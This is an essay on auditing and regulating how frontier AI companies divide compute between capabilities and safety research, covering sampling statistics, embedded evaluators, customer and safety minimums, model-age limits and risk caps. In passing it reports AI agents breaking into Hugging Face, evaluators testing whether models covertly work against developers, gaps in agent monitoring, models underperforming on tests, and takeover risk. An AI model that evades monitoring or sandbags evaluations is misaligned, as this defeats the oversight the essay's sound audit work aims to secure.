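Dean and Larsen's scheme begins with a database of everything the company's chips do. Each entry records one workload's GPU-hours, chip type and run period. The other fields depend on the kind of workload.

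| Workload | User | Other information in the entry |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | A named owner | Code and datasets; links to the jobs and agents it started, and to any agent that started it |
| External inference | The customer's account or access key | Model; amount of text processed; whether the results feed into training |
| Internal inference | An access key | Model; amount of text processed; whether the results feed into training; links to any AI research jobs it launched |
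| Monitoring | A named owner | Model; amount of text processed; links to the workloads it monitors |

The company also keeps transcripts of what its models read and wrote, except where it has agreed not to retain the data.

The links matter because AI agents can start jobs themselves. Suppose a researcher asks an agent to improve a training method. The agent uses 400 GPU-hours of inference and launches 40 experiments, which use another 60,000 GPU-hours. An auditor who saw only the agent's own entry would count less than 1% of the compute used for the request.

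An hour on one type of chip can yield far more computation than an hour on another, so the company converts all its chip time into a common unit, such as hours on Nvidia's H100. The conversion ratio can noticeably change the share of compute attributed to safety. If safety researchers use 1 million hours on H100s and capabilities researchers use 1 million hours on a newer chip, safety's share of the raw hours is 50%. If each hour on the newer chip counts as two H100-hours, the safety share is 33%, and if it counts as 2.5, the share is 29%. Either ratio could be right, because a chip's advantage varies with the job. Dean and Larsen therefore propose that companies publish their ratios. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) warn in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that technical ambiguities in counting compute create loopholes in laws that rely on compute thresholds. They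 want accounting standards that are hard to game and that do not discourage companies from reducing risks. A rule that counted safety tests toward a company's limit on capabilities compute might discourage the company from running them.

AI models and human reviewers next sort the workloads into capabilities and non-capabilities work, under the broad definition of capabilities compute. Their mistakes may not cancel out, because one category is so much larger than the other. In Dean and Larsen's example of a company that is not slowing down, capabilities research takes 64% of compute and non-capabilities research 4%. If the reviewers misclassified 5% of the capabilities compute as non-capabilities and made no opposite mistakes, the company would publish figures of 60.8% and 7.2%. The capabilities figure would be 5% too low, but the non-capabilities figure would be 80% too high.

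People could not read a log of this size unaided, and AI reviewers have their own problems. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes how METR investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. METR had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, and 1.2 million file fragments from the agents' message board. It used AI to read them, spent roughly $400,000 in credits for running the models, and repeatedly had to ask OpenAI to raise the limit on how fast METR could process text. The investigators still doubted the accuracy of what the AI reported. An auditor in the same position would depend on the company it was auditing for access to the AI needed to do the audit.

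Finally, the company publishes its compute allocation, the conversion ratios, its methods, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It also describes about 30 randomly chosen projects from the non-capabilities category. Dean and Larsen suggest including the disclosure in the framework that large developers must publish under California's SB 53, then moving it as soon as possible to a channel with real liability, such as financial reporting. They expect this to prompt a good deal of internal checking, because the chief executive and the board would want to be sure they were not making false statements.

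### Does the log account for all the chips?

An auditor can start by comparing the log with the hardware's capacity. A company with 100,000 chips has 33.6 million GPU-hours available in two weeks. If it reports that 7% were idle, the log should contain about 31.2 million. If the entries add up to only 30 million, 1.2 million GPU-hours are unaccounted for. That is 3.7% of the available hours, almost as much as the non-capabilities category in the example above.

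The auditor needs separate evidence for the idle compute figure, because the company estimates it and could overstate it to hide a gap in its records. The auditor also needs a list of chips that comes at least partly from other sources. Purchase records would help identify chips the company owns. For rented chips, cloud providers already know roughly how much compute a customer used, and can often tell whether it was for large-scale training or inference, without reading the customer's data.

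If the totals match, the auditor knows the company has accounted for the chips on the list. The entries could still be false, and technical ways of proving what a chip ran are less mature than bookkeeping. Meanwhile, the auditor can read the code for some of the jobs, check that the datasets and finished models exist, and ask the jobs' owners what the work was for.

### The 6% estimate

Dean and Larsen doubt that this basic version would withstand a company determined to cheat. They worry about misclassified research, compute held outside the company, and deception by executives or by employees acting without leadership's knowledge. Some of this could happen without an outright lie, for example if staff learned which descriptions reviewers tended to accept. They therefore want companies to state explicitly in each disclosure that they are not doing misclassified capabilities work or using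 outside compute for it.

Dean and Larsen estimate that additional measures could hold the error to about 6%, even against a company trying hard to cheat. They base this on reasoning about a system that companies have yet to build, not on trials in which one team tried to deceive another. They also write that they published quickly because of the urgency and are "not very confident in any given detail" of the proposal.

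The possibility of cheating greatly affects how far off such a number could be. Suppose 2% of a company's compute is missing from the log, reviewers misclassify work that uses 3%, and the unit conversion is off by 1%. If these errors are random and unrelated, they will often offset one another, and their typical combined size is about 3.7 percentage points (the square root of 2² + 3² + 1²). A company that wants to hide capabilities research will try to push every error in the same direction. If it succeeds, the errors add up to six percentage points.

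A tight cap is harder to check than the deep cut discussed earlier. Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities compute from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, by about a year. With a six-point error, a company that reported 15% could be using 21%, which is 40% more than the cap allows. That is still about two-thirds less than the 66% in the example, so auditors could confirm a large slowdown but not that the company had obeyed the cap.

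### What a sample of 30 projects can catch

Outsiders can use the published project descriptions to test the sorting. If a share *p* of the compute in the non-capabilities category went to capabilities research, the chance of drawing at least one mislabelled project is 1 − (1 − *p*)³⁰. The earlier example of a 10% error used this formula. If readers recognise only half of the mislabelled projects they see, their chance of finding at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*/2)³⁰.

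| Share of the category mislabelled | Chance of exposure if readers recognise every case | If they recognise half | Draws needed for a 95% chance, if they recognise every case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 26% | 14% | 299 |
| 5% | 79% | 53% | 59 |
| 10% | 96% | 79% | 29 |
| 20% | 99.9% | 96% | 14 |

These figures assume that a project's chance of selection is proportional to its compute. Suppose the category contains 1,000 projects, and a single mislabelled one uses 10% of the compute. A sample of 30 would include that project 96% of the time, compared with only 3% if every project had an equal chance of selection. The auditor, rather than the company, should draw the sample, and only after the company has submitted its final list.

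Readers can also conclude too much from a clean sample. If they find nothing mislabelled in 30 draws and would have recognised every case, they can be 95% confident that less than about 9.5% of the category is mislabelled. If the category takes 4% of the company's compute, hidden capabilities research could take up to 0.4% of the company's compute. That hardly matters for a cap, but for a promise to safety researchers it means nearly a tenth of the reported compute might have gone elsewhere. If readers recognise only half the cases, the 9.5% limit rises to about 19%.

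Honest companies will sometimes mislabel projects too. If 3% of a company's non-capabilities compute is mislabelled through ordinary confusion, a sample of 30 will include at least one mislabelled project 60% of the time. An auditor could investigate only after finding four or more. The honest company would then be investigated about 1% of the time, and a company with 20% mislabelled would be caught about 88% of the time, if the auditor recognises every mislabelled project.

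Frequent disclosure makes small violations easier to find. Twenty-six samples a year amount to 780 draws. If 1% of the log were mislabelled throughout the year, the chance of exposing it would be above 99.9%, or about 98% if readers had an independent 50% chance of recognising each mislabelled case drawn. But repeated draws will not help if readers cannot recognise a certain kind of project at all, and compute that never entered the log cannot be drawn.

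### Accountants and embedded evaluators

Financial auditors test samples of a client's records and judge whether its published statements are fair. Ankura's *Fraud Risk And Failure To Prevent Fraud Through The Auditor's Lens* (2026), a consultancy's article on British practice, cautions that these audits are not designed to identify fraud and that auditors rarely find it directly through ordinary procedures. They look harder when a whistleblower or another warning sign gives them reason to. A compute audit that worked the same way would probably be good at finding careless records and inconsistent labels, but much worse at detecting the planned deception that Dean and Larsen fear.

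Proposals for auditing AI companies have also tended to concern matters other than compute use. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) draws on more mature fields of auditing for its design principles, but it covers safety and security practices.

Evaluators who work inside a company should be harder to mislead than visiting accountants, because they can follow work as it happens. In September 2026, Amodei pledged to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, and Altman promised to do the same.

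OpenAI had already tried something similar on a small scale. Between 21 July and 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to examine how OpenAI monitors its AI agents, as The Straits Times reported in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The researchers could see internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff, but they had an escort on site and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises. They found several flaws, one of which could have left hundreds of an agent's actions unmonitored. OpenAI said it had since fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this. An honest company's compute log could have similar gaps without its staff knowing.

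OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. The company could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed. AI companies have reason to be cautious, because evaluators might take proprietary information to rivals. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes work on "confidential" auditing, in which developers would not have to share their models with the auditor. In a compute audit, this confidentiality would have to cover code and datasets too.

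METR has six researchers with employee-level access at Anthropic. Jacob Krell, a security specialist quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, welcomes the arrangement but argues that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He points out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure, while METR's researchers would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. A standard compute log would ease this problem, because a small team can draw a random sample from it instead of reading whatever comes to its attention.

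OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months to study whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. They will see selected models, training data, evaluation results and records of flagged behaviour. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, calls the four groups credible but sees the terms as a retreat from Altman's pledge. OpenAI presented the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention the pledge. The initial assessments cover alignment and safeguards, so they are unlikely to show the public how OpenAI divides its compute.

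The bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which OpenAI supports, would require frontier companies to have embedded evaluators, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). Bogen, who directs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology, doubts that outside testing can change a company's conduct unless other tools back it up. For compute, those tools could include the power to order a corrected disclosure or to penalise a false one.

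Krywko (2026), in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reports that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. This should be less of a problem for compute auditors than for people who test models, because GPU-hours do not get harder to count as models improve. However, auditors may well find it harder to classify the research that uses those hours.

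### Who pays the evaluators

Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic will pay for the work, which is led by Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. They have also run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. In an open letter, a group of evaluators objected to such ties, arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess.

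Companies usually pay their financial auditors too, so a fee alone hardly disqualifies Accenture. The joint business is a more serious concern, because it means Accenture has more than the evaluation fee to lose from an unwelcome finding. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no settled standards for evaluators' funding, access and reporting. It is also discussing trials with nonprofits that would fund their own work.

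Self-funded evaluators are more independent, but they may not be able to afford the work. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that "the problem, as always, is money" (*AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026). *AViD Workshop 2026* also describes outside evaluators as short of resources and able to see little of how companies develop their models. If each fortnightly compute audit used as many model credits as METR's single investigation, the credits would cost more than $10 million a year for each company audited. That is very little compared with the almost $9 billion Anthropic spent on compute in half a year, but a lot for a nonprofit. A levy on developers, paid into a fund that chose the auditors, would be one way to pay for audits without giving the companies influence over them.

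### What employees can add

Interviews can supply evidence that a log lacks, particularly about intention. An auditor could ask the owner of a sampled project why the team ran it, and separately ask the people who received the results how they used them. If the owner describes a study of deception and the recipients describe a faster way to train the next model, the auditor has found a discrepancy that chip counts would not show. The shortfall in OpenAI's promised 20%, for example, came to light through employees.

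Current agreements limit the use of such evidence. Apollo cannot publish information from its discussions with OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. OpenAI may also ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable. These terms protect OpenAI from having mistaken or careless remarks published. They would also make it hard to report a shortfall in safety compute that employees described but no accessible document confirmed.

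In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees. A spokesperson told CNBC that they had violated company policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. He feared that OpenAI would cut corners on safety as a result. OpenAI disputed that description and said it was committed to embedding external assessors and was completing contracts with them.

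Both accounts could be partly true, since a message to an evaluator might also contain information that company policy restricts. The public evidence does not show whether OpenAI would have treated the same conduct differently with another recipient. But an employee who read about the dismissals could reasonably hesitate before answering an evaluator's questions. A written rule about what staff may tell evaluators would remove some of that doubt and help the company identify real breaches of confidence.

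Fear of dismissal can greatly reduce the chance that misreporting is exposed. Suppose 50 people know that a company is misreporting its compute, and each has a 2% chance of reporting it within a year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one comes forward is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. If fear cuts each person's chance to 1%, that falls to about 39%. In reality their decisions would not be independent, because the same threat can deter all of them at once.

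Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, sees signs that the Congress elected in November 2026 might have supermajorities for whistleblower protections for AI staff, though he is less sure of this than of support for chip export controls. For a compute audit, the protections would have to cover staff who report a false allocation figure even when no catastrophe is imminent.

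### An audited company and a rival state

A domestic audit gets much of its force from the regulator's legal powers. The regulator can demand a cloud provider's invoices, and the law can protect an engineer who reveals a deception. Executives may decide that misreporting a few percentage points of compute is not worth the risk of prosecution, even if the auditor would probably miss it.

Between rival states, most of these advantages disappear. A government that wanted to cheat could influence the logs, the invoices and the choice of staff whom inspectors meet, and an engineer who told foreign inspectors the truth might go to prison. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI*, by Amodo, a group that builds verification tools, therefore aims for claims that one country can prove, so that the other need not trust assertions and documents. *A system overview for near term low trust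 AI compute verification* even describes a design with no digital component that both sides must trust. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* also treats giving the US government a clearer view of its own companies as separate from verification between parties that distrust each other.

Such tools are not ready for use. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, predicts, as IFP does, that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres. The United States could still show Chinese officials the audited disclosures of American companies, but those officials would have to trust an auditor who worked under American law and might be paid by the company.

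## Rules that avoid judging purpose

Experts can disagree about whether an experiment was safety research even after reading its code, but they will rarely disagree about whether the company published the results. Several proposals therefore replace the question of purpose with an easier one, such as whether the company ran a workload for a customer, released the results or used a recent model to help. Any such rule will let through some capabilities research and block some useful work.

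In August 2026 the AI Futures Project offered the US government four options: a temporary pause on improving frontier models, minimum shares of compute for customers and for published safety research, a limit on which models may help with AI research, and a cap on the risk a company may create. It recommends starting with the pause, which is easiest to enforce, then adopting either the minimum shares or the limit on models, but not both, and working towards the risk cap.

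### A minimum share for customers

Under an external-inference minimum, a company must use at least a set share of its compute, for example 70%, to run models for outside customers. An auditor has to confirm that the work was inference, which is a separate technical problem, but does not have to ask what the customers wanted it for. The company also keeps earning money from its chips.

The rule limits capabilities compute even if everything the company says about its safety research is false. In Dean and Larsen's example of a company that is not slowing down, capabilities research uses 64% of compute. A 70% minimum leaves 30% for everything else, so the company would have to cut its capabilities compute by more than half, however it labelled its projects.

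At 100%, the minimum becomes a pause. The company could not train anything and would have to leave idle any chips that customers did not need. The AI Futures Project concedes that companies might stockpile training data beforehand and that their staff would keep finding more efficient ways to run existing models.

Because the outputs a model produces for customers can be used as training data, the group proposes that companies agree not to train on customer data or to buy AI-generated data from outside. An auditor would check this by tracing where training data came from.

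A minimum share does not limit the absolute amount of unrestricted compute. If the company's total compute doubled, the unrestricted 30% would equal 60% of the old total, almost as much as the company used for capabilities research before the rule. To keep the unrestricted amount constant, the regulator would have to raise the minimum from 70% to 85%.

The company also needs enough customers. In the same example, customers use only 19% of its compute. If demand stayed the same and the rule counted only chips in use, the company could run about 27% of its compute and would have to switch off the rest. It would presumably cut prices first. That might be good for customers, but it makes the cost of the rule hard to predict.

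A customer minimum can also block work that few people would want to stop. IFP would like some of the resources freed from risky research to go to applied systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. Training the next AlphaFold is not external inference, so it would compete with capabilities research for the remaining 30%. IFP also thinks near-term rules should target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm, but a customer minimum restricts harmless training just as tightly.

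The AI Futures Project believes the government could require companies to slow down now, with little preparation. In the comments on its blog, one reader objects that no federal statute explicitly mentions compute allocation, and estimates that a new law would take four to six years to produce an enforceable rule. Another replies that Congress can pass a bill within days in an emergency. A disaster might well speed up lawmaking, but the people writing a rule in its aftermath would have little time to settle what counts as a customer.

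### Safety research that everyone can read

An external-inference minimum slows capabilities research without producing any safety research. The AI Futures Project would therefore add a second minimum, eventually about 25% of compute, for safety research that the company publishes. It credits the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger with inspiring the idea. Auditors would mainly check that the company had published the work, so they would not have to decide whether each project was safety or capabilities research.

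The argument for publication is that a company that did capabilities research on this compute would bear the whole cost and share the gain with all its competitors. Outsiders could also spot flagrant violations by reading the results.

This argument is weaker because the minimum is compulsory. The company must pay for the compute whether or not it does capabilities research, so it will compare what different published projects are worth to it. Suppose a faster training method is worth $100 million to a company that keeps it secret but only $20 million if rivals learn it too, while a study of deception is worth $5 million. Even when published, the training method is worth more to the company than the safety study. The incentive to choose capabilities research disappears only if the company loses more by helping rivals than it gains, which is more likely for a market leader than for a company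 trying to catch up. The company may also get a head start on its rivals, depending on how soon it must publish.

Requiring publication can also damage safety research. If companies had to release all their code, they might keep production code and algorithms out of their safety experiments to stop them leaking. Researchers would then study older or simpler systems, and a method that detected deception in those might fail on the model customers use. The AI Futures Project accepts this trade-off, in which more openness makes the rule easier to enforce and capabilities research less attractive but can make the safety work less relevant.

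Its compromise starts with a minimum of about 5%, low enough that the public could tolerate all of it going to capabilities research. Companies would publish the results of every workload on this compute. They would also publish the code, apart from approved exceptions such as code that would reveal a model's architecture. Researchers could ask outside auditors for further redactions in particular cases. The auditors would see the full records and would have to make sure any capabilities progress was published. Once the arrangement seemed to produce safety progress without much capabilities progress, the regulator would raise the minimum to about 25%.

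The exceptions bring back part of the original problem, since an auditor who must prevent companies from hiding capabilities progress has to recognise it. But the auditor would have to make that judgement mainly when a company asked to withhold something, rather than for every workload.

Some safety research would need exceptions for other reasons. A test of whether a model can help design a pathogen becomes less useful once developers can train on the questions, and publishing good answers could be dangerous. A company that had to publish its results might also avoid experiments likely to show its own models behaving badly. But a rule that checked only publication would accept a chest X-ray model unrelated to AI safety. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, thezvi finds a minimum share for safety appealing but sees "obvious problems pinning down what that means". Publishing a project makes misclassifying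 it less harmful, but someone still has to decide which topics qualify.

Published findings could also advance everyone's models. The AI Futures Project assumes that spending 25% of compute on safety research advances capabilities as much as spending 5% on capabilities research. That estimate may cover only what a company learns from its own work. If so, publication could multiply the effect. If three companies of equal size made discoveries that did not overlap, each would gain the equivalent of 5% from its own safety research and 10% from its rivals'. Including the 5% it spent on capabilities directly, its effective capabilities compute would be 20% instead of 10%. Real discoveries would overlap, so 20% is closer to an upper limit than a forecast. Foreign developers would benefit too. The group considers it less desirable for the United States to open all its AI research alone than under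 an international deal, so it limits its domestic proposal to safety research.

AI companies have published detailed research before. According to *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, OpenAI released detailed information on GPT-3's architecture, training recipe and data in 2020, and Google published detailed findings in 2022 on how compute, data and architecture affect capabilities. Both companies had much less AI revenue to protect then.

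### Donated compute and private audits

Under the AI Futures Project's proposal, a company could also meet the safety minimum by donating compute to outside AI safety nonprofits. The company would no longer choose the projects, and an auditor would only have to confirm that the recipients received and used the compute. Someone would still have to decide which nonprofits qualified and whether they were doing safety research, although a nonprofit with no commercial model has less reason to disguise capabilities work.

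Nonprofits might struggle to use so much compute. At a company with 100,000 chips, 25% is 25,000 chips running all year, or 219 million GPU-hours. A small research group may not have the staff to design enough worthwhile experiments. It also needs models to study, and donated chips do not give it access to the company's newest one. If the group also evaluates the donor's models, its dependence on the donated compute could make it reluctant to publish unwelcome findings.

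The AI Futures Project considers one alternative competitive with publication. Companies would keep their safety research private, and the regulator would adjust the minimum based on auditors' estimates of the capability gains, as described earlier. This would let researchers work with production code and current models without giving secrets to competitors.

This arrangement no longer avoids judging purpose, because auditors would have to confirm that the work was safety research. They would also have to put a number on an idea that the company may not have used yet. It is also unclear whether the regulator should raise or lower the minimum. If one-fifth of safety compute in effect advanced capabilities, the regulator could raise the minimum from 25% to about 31%, so that 25 points of safety work remained after subtracting the overlap. But this would also raise the gain in capabilities from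 5 points to about 6. Lowering the minimum would reduce both the gain in capabilities and the amount of safety research.

### Opening all AI research

Ajeya Cotra, who works at the evaluator METR, argues in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence for opening up far more than safety research. She was responding to *AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's scenario of an agreement between the United States and China. Under the scenario's "total research transparency", everyone could see almost anything a company's AI researchers could see. Outsiders could also run the same experiments, though model weights, customer data and a small amount of other sensitive information would stay protected.

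Her case draws on METR's Frontier Risk Report, for which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta answered questions about the risk of losing control of their models. METR had to show that each question was obviously connected to that risk. It could ask whether a model reasoned in a form people could not read, but it could not make open-ended requests, such as asking for a detailed description of how a company trained its models. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers. For months, while the companies decided what to redact, only a small group within METR could discuss all the information. A friend of Cotra's compared the process to auditing a building's security by asking the owner about unlocked doors instead of requesting the blueprints.

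Cotra argues that with total transparency, outside scientists would not have to know in advance which facts mattered. Once they agreed that a practice was dangerous, checking for it would be almost trivial. Rule-writers would have less need to anticipate every edge case. Researchers at competing companies, who have relevant expertise and a reason to expose cheating, could object as soon as a company violated the spirit of a rule.

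She is persuasive about access to facts, but agreement about what the facts mean may be harder to get. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* discusses an episode in the scenario in which a Chinese company gets promising results in continual learning, which lets a model keep learning while it works. The work is open, so researchers around the world quickly notice it and begin to argue about it. The critique objects that the plan offers no procedure for settling such disagreements short of "complete destruction". Two governments that can both see the experiment may still disagree about whether they should have prohibited it. People could also use some of the published methods to improve models that anyone can download, outside the agreement's control.

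Cotra acknowledges that the policy would mean forcing the world's most powerful companies to give up extremely valuable intellectual property, and the United States to give up much of its lead over China. She thinks the world will probably have to settle for a narrower system based on third-party audits.

### Limits on the models that assist research

Another rule would restrict which AI models researchers can use, rather than their compute. The AI Futures Project suggests that companies should conduct AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. Anthropic has a similar voluntary wait of 14 days, but it applies only to research aimed at improving capabilities. If a rule covered all AI research, auditors would need to know the model's age and whether it was used for AI research, but they would not need to judge the research's purpose.

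The effect of a nine-month delay depends on how fast models improve. IFP cites evidence that the length of software tasks models can complete has doubled roughly every seven months. At that rate, a nine-month-old model could complete tasks about two-fifths as long as the newest model could. The fraction would be about one-fifth if the doubling time were four months, and 1/512 if it were one month. The rule therefore restricts companies little if progress is slow and severely if it becomes extremely fast. The AI Futures Project hopes this will appeal to people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself, who would expect the rule to have little effect.

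Companies would also probably release new models to the public before using them for their own AI research, which would give society more time to respond. And because of the delay, it would take longer for a model to become capable enough to sabotage AI research or align its successor to itself.

But the rule would let a company spend all its research compute on capabilities, provided its assistants were old enough. It would also deny safety researchers their best assistants. The AI Futures Project would ideally exempt testing, monitoring and safety research, but exempting safety research would again require someone to judge purpose. The project suggests dropping the exemptions if they prove too complicated or too easy to game. Another possibility is to allow safety research only on the published safety compute, so that auditors could treat all other AI research as capabilities research.

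A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project blog worries that capabilities would build up without real-world feedback on whether the models were aligned. The reader also points out that it is hard to say when training ends, because developers often adjust finished models. It would be even harder if models kept learning after release, though frontier models do not yet do this, according to the legal and security publication Lawfare. If the nine months ran from the end of the original training, an old model might have gained new abilities since. Counting from the last update instead would mean that a model that learned every day never became old enough.

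A model-age limit also needs audited compute records, because the company could otherwise do the prohibited work on chips that nobody monitors effectively. Lifland makes the same point about delays before internal use.

### How minimums and caps affect the pace

Dean and Larsen would cap capabilities research directly rather than limit it through minimum shares, leaving the company more freedom over the rest of its compute. The table compares their two examples with the AI Futures Project's suggested minimums.

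| Use of compute | Example without a slowdown | Example with a slowdown | AI Futures Project minimums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% | At least 70% |
| Customer inference that feeds into training | 2% | 1% | Forbidden |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% | 11% | No separate share |
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% | At most 5% |
| Non-capabilities research | 4% | 11% | At least 25%, for published safety research |
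| Idle | 7% | 7% | No separate share |

A company that made Dean and Larsen's deep cut would still miss both minimums. The minimums also leave too little compute for classifiers, which in both examples use about one-fifth as much as serving customers. At that ratio, a company that devoted 70% of its compute to customers would need about 15% for classifiers and could not also devote 25% to safety research. To avoid penalising companies for protecting the public from misuse, the regulator would have to count classifiers as part of customer service or accept a lower minimum.

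The AI Futures Project used its own forecasting model to study the minimums. It assumed the minimums took effect once AI could fully automate software engineering. It also assumed that 5% of compute went to capabilities research and that safety research advanced capabilities as much as another 5% would. This is roughly equivalent to a 90% external-inference minimum with no safety requirement. The baselines used the median assumptions of two of the group's forecasters.

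The group concludes that constant shares provide most of their extra time while models are still relatively weak. It would prefer to have that time later, when models pose more danger but can also do more of the safety research. In its modelling, the nine-month rule allows faster progress than the minimums at lower capability levels and slower progress at higher ones. Nobody has observed the process being modelled, so the difference in timing is probably more reliable than any exact number of months. Dean and Larsen expect a year's delay from a 15% cap. They think this would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and they would use it to put a more durable policy in place.

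A high customer minimum may also rule out a useful source of safety compute. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model in which extra safety compute can come from customers or from capabilities research. In the model, taking it from customers does not change when new capabilities arrive, while taking it from capabilities research gives safety researchers more time before each advance but makes customers wait longer for better models.

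In Gan's baseline, moving compute from customers to safety, mostly early on, cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower. The best rule he tested that also cut capabilities research lowered the probability by at most one more percentage point. These figures depend on assumptions about how quickly safety research reduces risk, which nobody knows. Still, they suggest that a 70% minimum could be counterproductive if it stopped a company from moving compute from customers to safety. Gan finds that committing to a fixed share before anyone knows how productive safety research will be has little downside, unless the research also advances capabilities.

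### Measured capability and assessed risk

A regulator could set the shares according to how fast models improve. The AI Futures Project suggests measuring this with something like the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and including private tests to make gaming harder. If the regulator wanted the index to rise by no more than 10 points a year and it rose by 15, the regulator could raise the customer minimum from 70% to 80%, regardless of whether the excess came from capabilities research, safety research or better chips.

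The adjustment would come after the advance that prompted it, which is a serious weakness if progress is accelerating. Companies would also have a reason to make their models underperform on the tests. A general index can rise because models get better at harmless tasks, so the group suggests focusing on risky capabilities such as automating AI research.

Of these rules, a cap on assessed risk is the least tied to compute. Several outside assessors with employee-level access would estimate the chance that a company's operations would cause a catastrophe over a coming period. The government would combine their estimates, using the same weights for every company, and require the result to stay below a limit. An experiment that might get out of control would count against the limit whether it was for safety or capabilities. Auditors would have to identify where AI systems were automating AI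 research, but they would not have to judge whether the research was meant to improve safety.

The AI Futures Project illustrates the limit with an example in which 1.5 years pass between AI that fully automates coding and AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Assessors in the example put the chance of an irreversible AI takeover at 75% if companies proceed at full speed. The group supposes that regulation could reduce this to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. Splitting that 40% among three companies allows each an average risk of roughly 1% a month, which the group calls enormously high. By comparison, the US aviation regulator allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

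Under a monthly limit, the total risk depends on how long the dangerous period lasts. If the risks were independent, three companies each running a 1% risk a month would reach a combined risk of 40% after about 17 months. If the slowdown stretched the dangerous period to 30 months, the same limit would allow a total of about 60%. To keep the total at 40%, the regulator would have to lower the monthly limit to just under 0.6%.

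The choice of assessors could matter as much as the limit. If three equally weighted assessors estimated a company's monthly risk at 0.3%, 1% and 4%, the average would be almost 1.8%, well over the limit. Without the most pessimistic assessor, it would be 0.65%, and the company would comply. There is no record of past AI takeovers to test these estimates against.

The cap's main attraction is that it rewards companies for becoming safer as well as for slowing down. Companies might, for example, agree to use safer algorithms that are ten times less efficient, and they could still advance capabilities when they had a strong case that this was safe. thezvi is most interested in this approach, though it would be difficult to carry out. But the AI Futures Project warns that the cap might not encourage long-term safety research, because a company can lower its risk this month without doing any.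 The cap is therefore a poor replacement for a promise to fund such research.

Assessors also need access that a company cannot withdraw when their findings become inconvenient. Another reader commenting on the AI Futures Project blog notes that METR's access at Anthropic is voluntary, and a reply contrasts this with bank examiners' legal right of access. Even a legal right would not protect assessors from political pressure. The AI Futures Project thinks corruption would be easier to catch under a compute minimum. If a company reported 70% external inference and its log showed 50%, an official who ignored the gap would have to explain a specific discrepancy, whereas a biased risk estimate could pass for an honest difference of opinion.

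## Telling training from inference by power draw and chip telemetry

Reserving a minimum share of compute for customers works only if an auditor can confirm that the chips were running models and not training them. Workload classification infers what kind of job a chip is running from signals such as power draw, temperature and memory use, without anyone reading the code or the data. The auditor can then compare the result with the company's log.

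The sceptics assume that an outside observer watching the chips at work cannot tell safety research from capabilities research. The published experiments test the easier task of telling training from inference.

### What training and inference do to a chip

Inference needs only a forward pass, in which a model turns an input into an output. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how to change each parameter to reduce the model's error, and an optimiser update, which makes the changes. It repeats all three steps many times. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) point out in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* that the backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. A chip therefore needs roughly three times as much energy to train on a page of text as to run a forward pass on it.

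Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, found that the brief weight update made training stand out more than any other step did. They expect the chip's memory speed to limit the update, so the arithmetic units have less to do and power draw dips.

In a large training run, the chips must combine their results before starting the next cycle. Power draw falls while they communicate and rises when they resume computing. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (2025) shows the resulting square wave in measurements of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model training on eight servers. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) found in similar measurements that the swings became more pronounced as the number of servers grew. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) put the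 rate at about one cycle per second.

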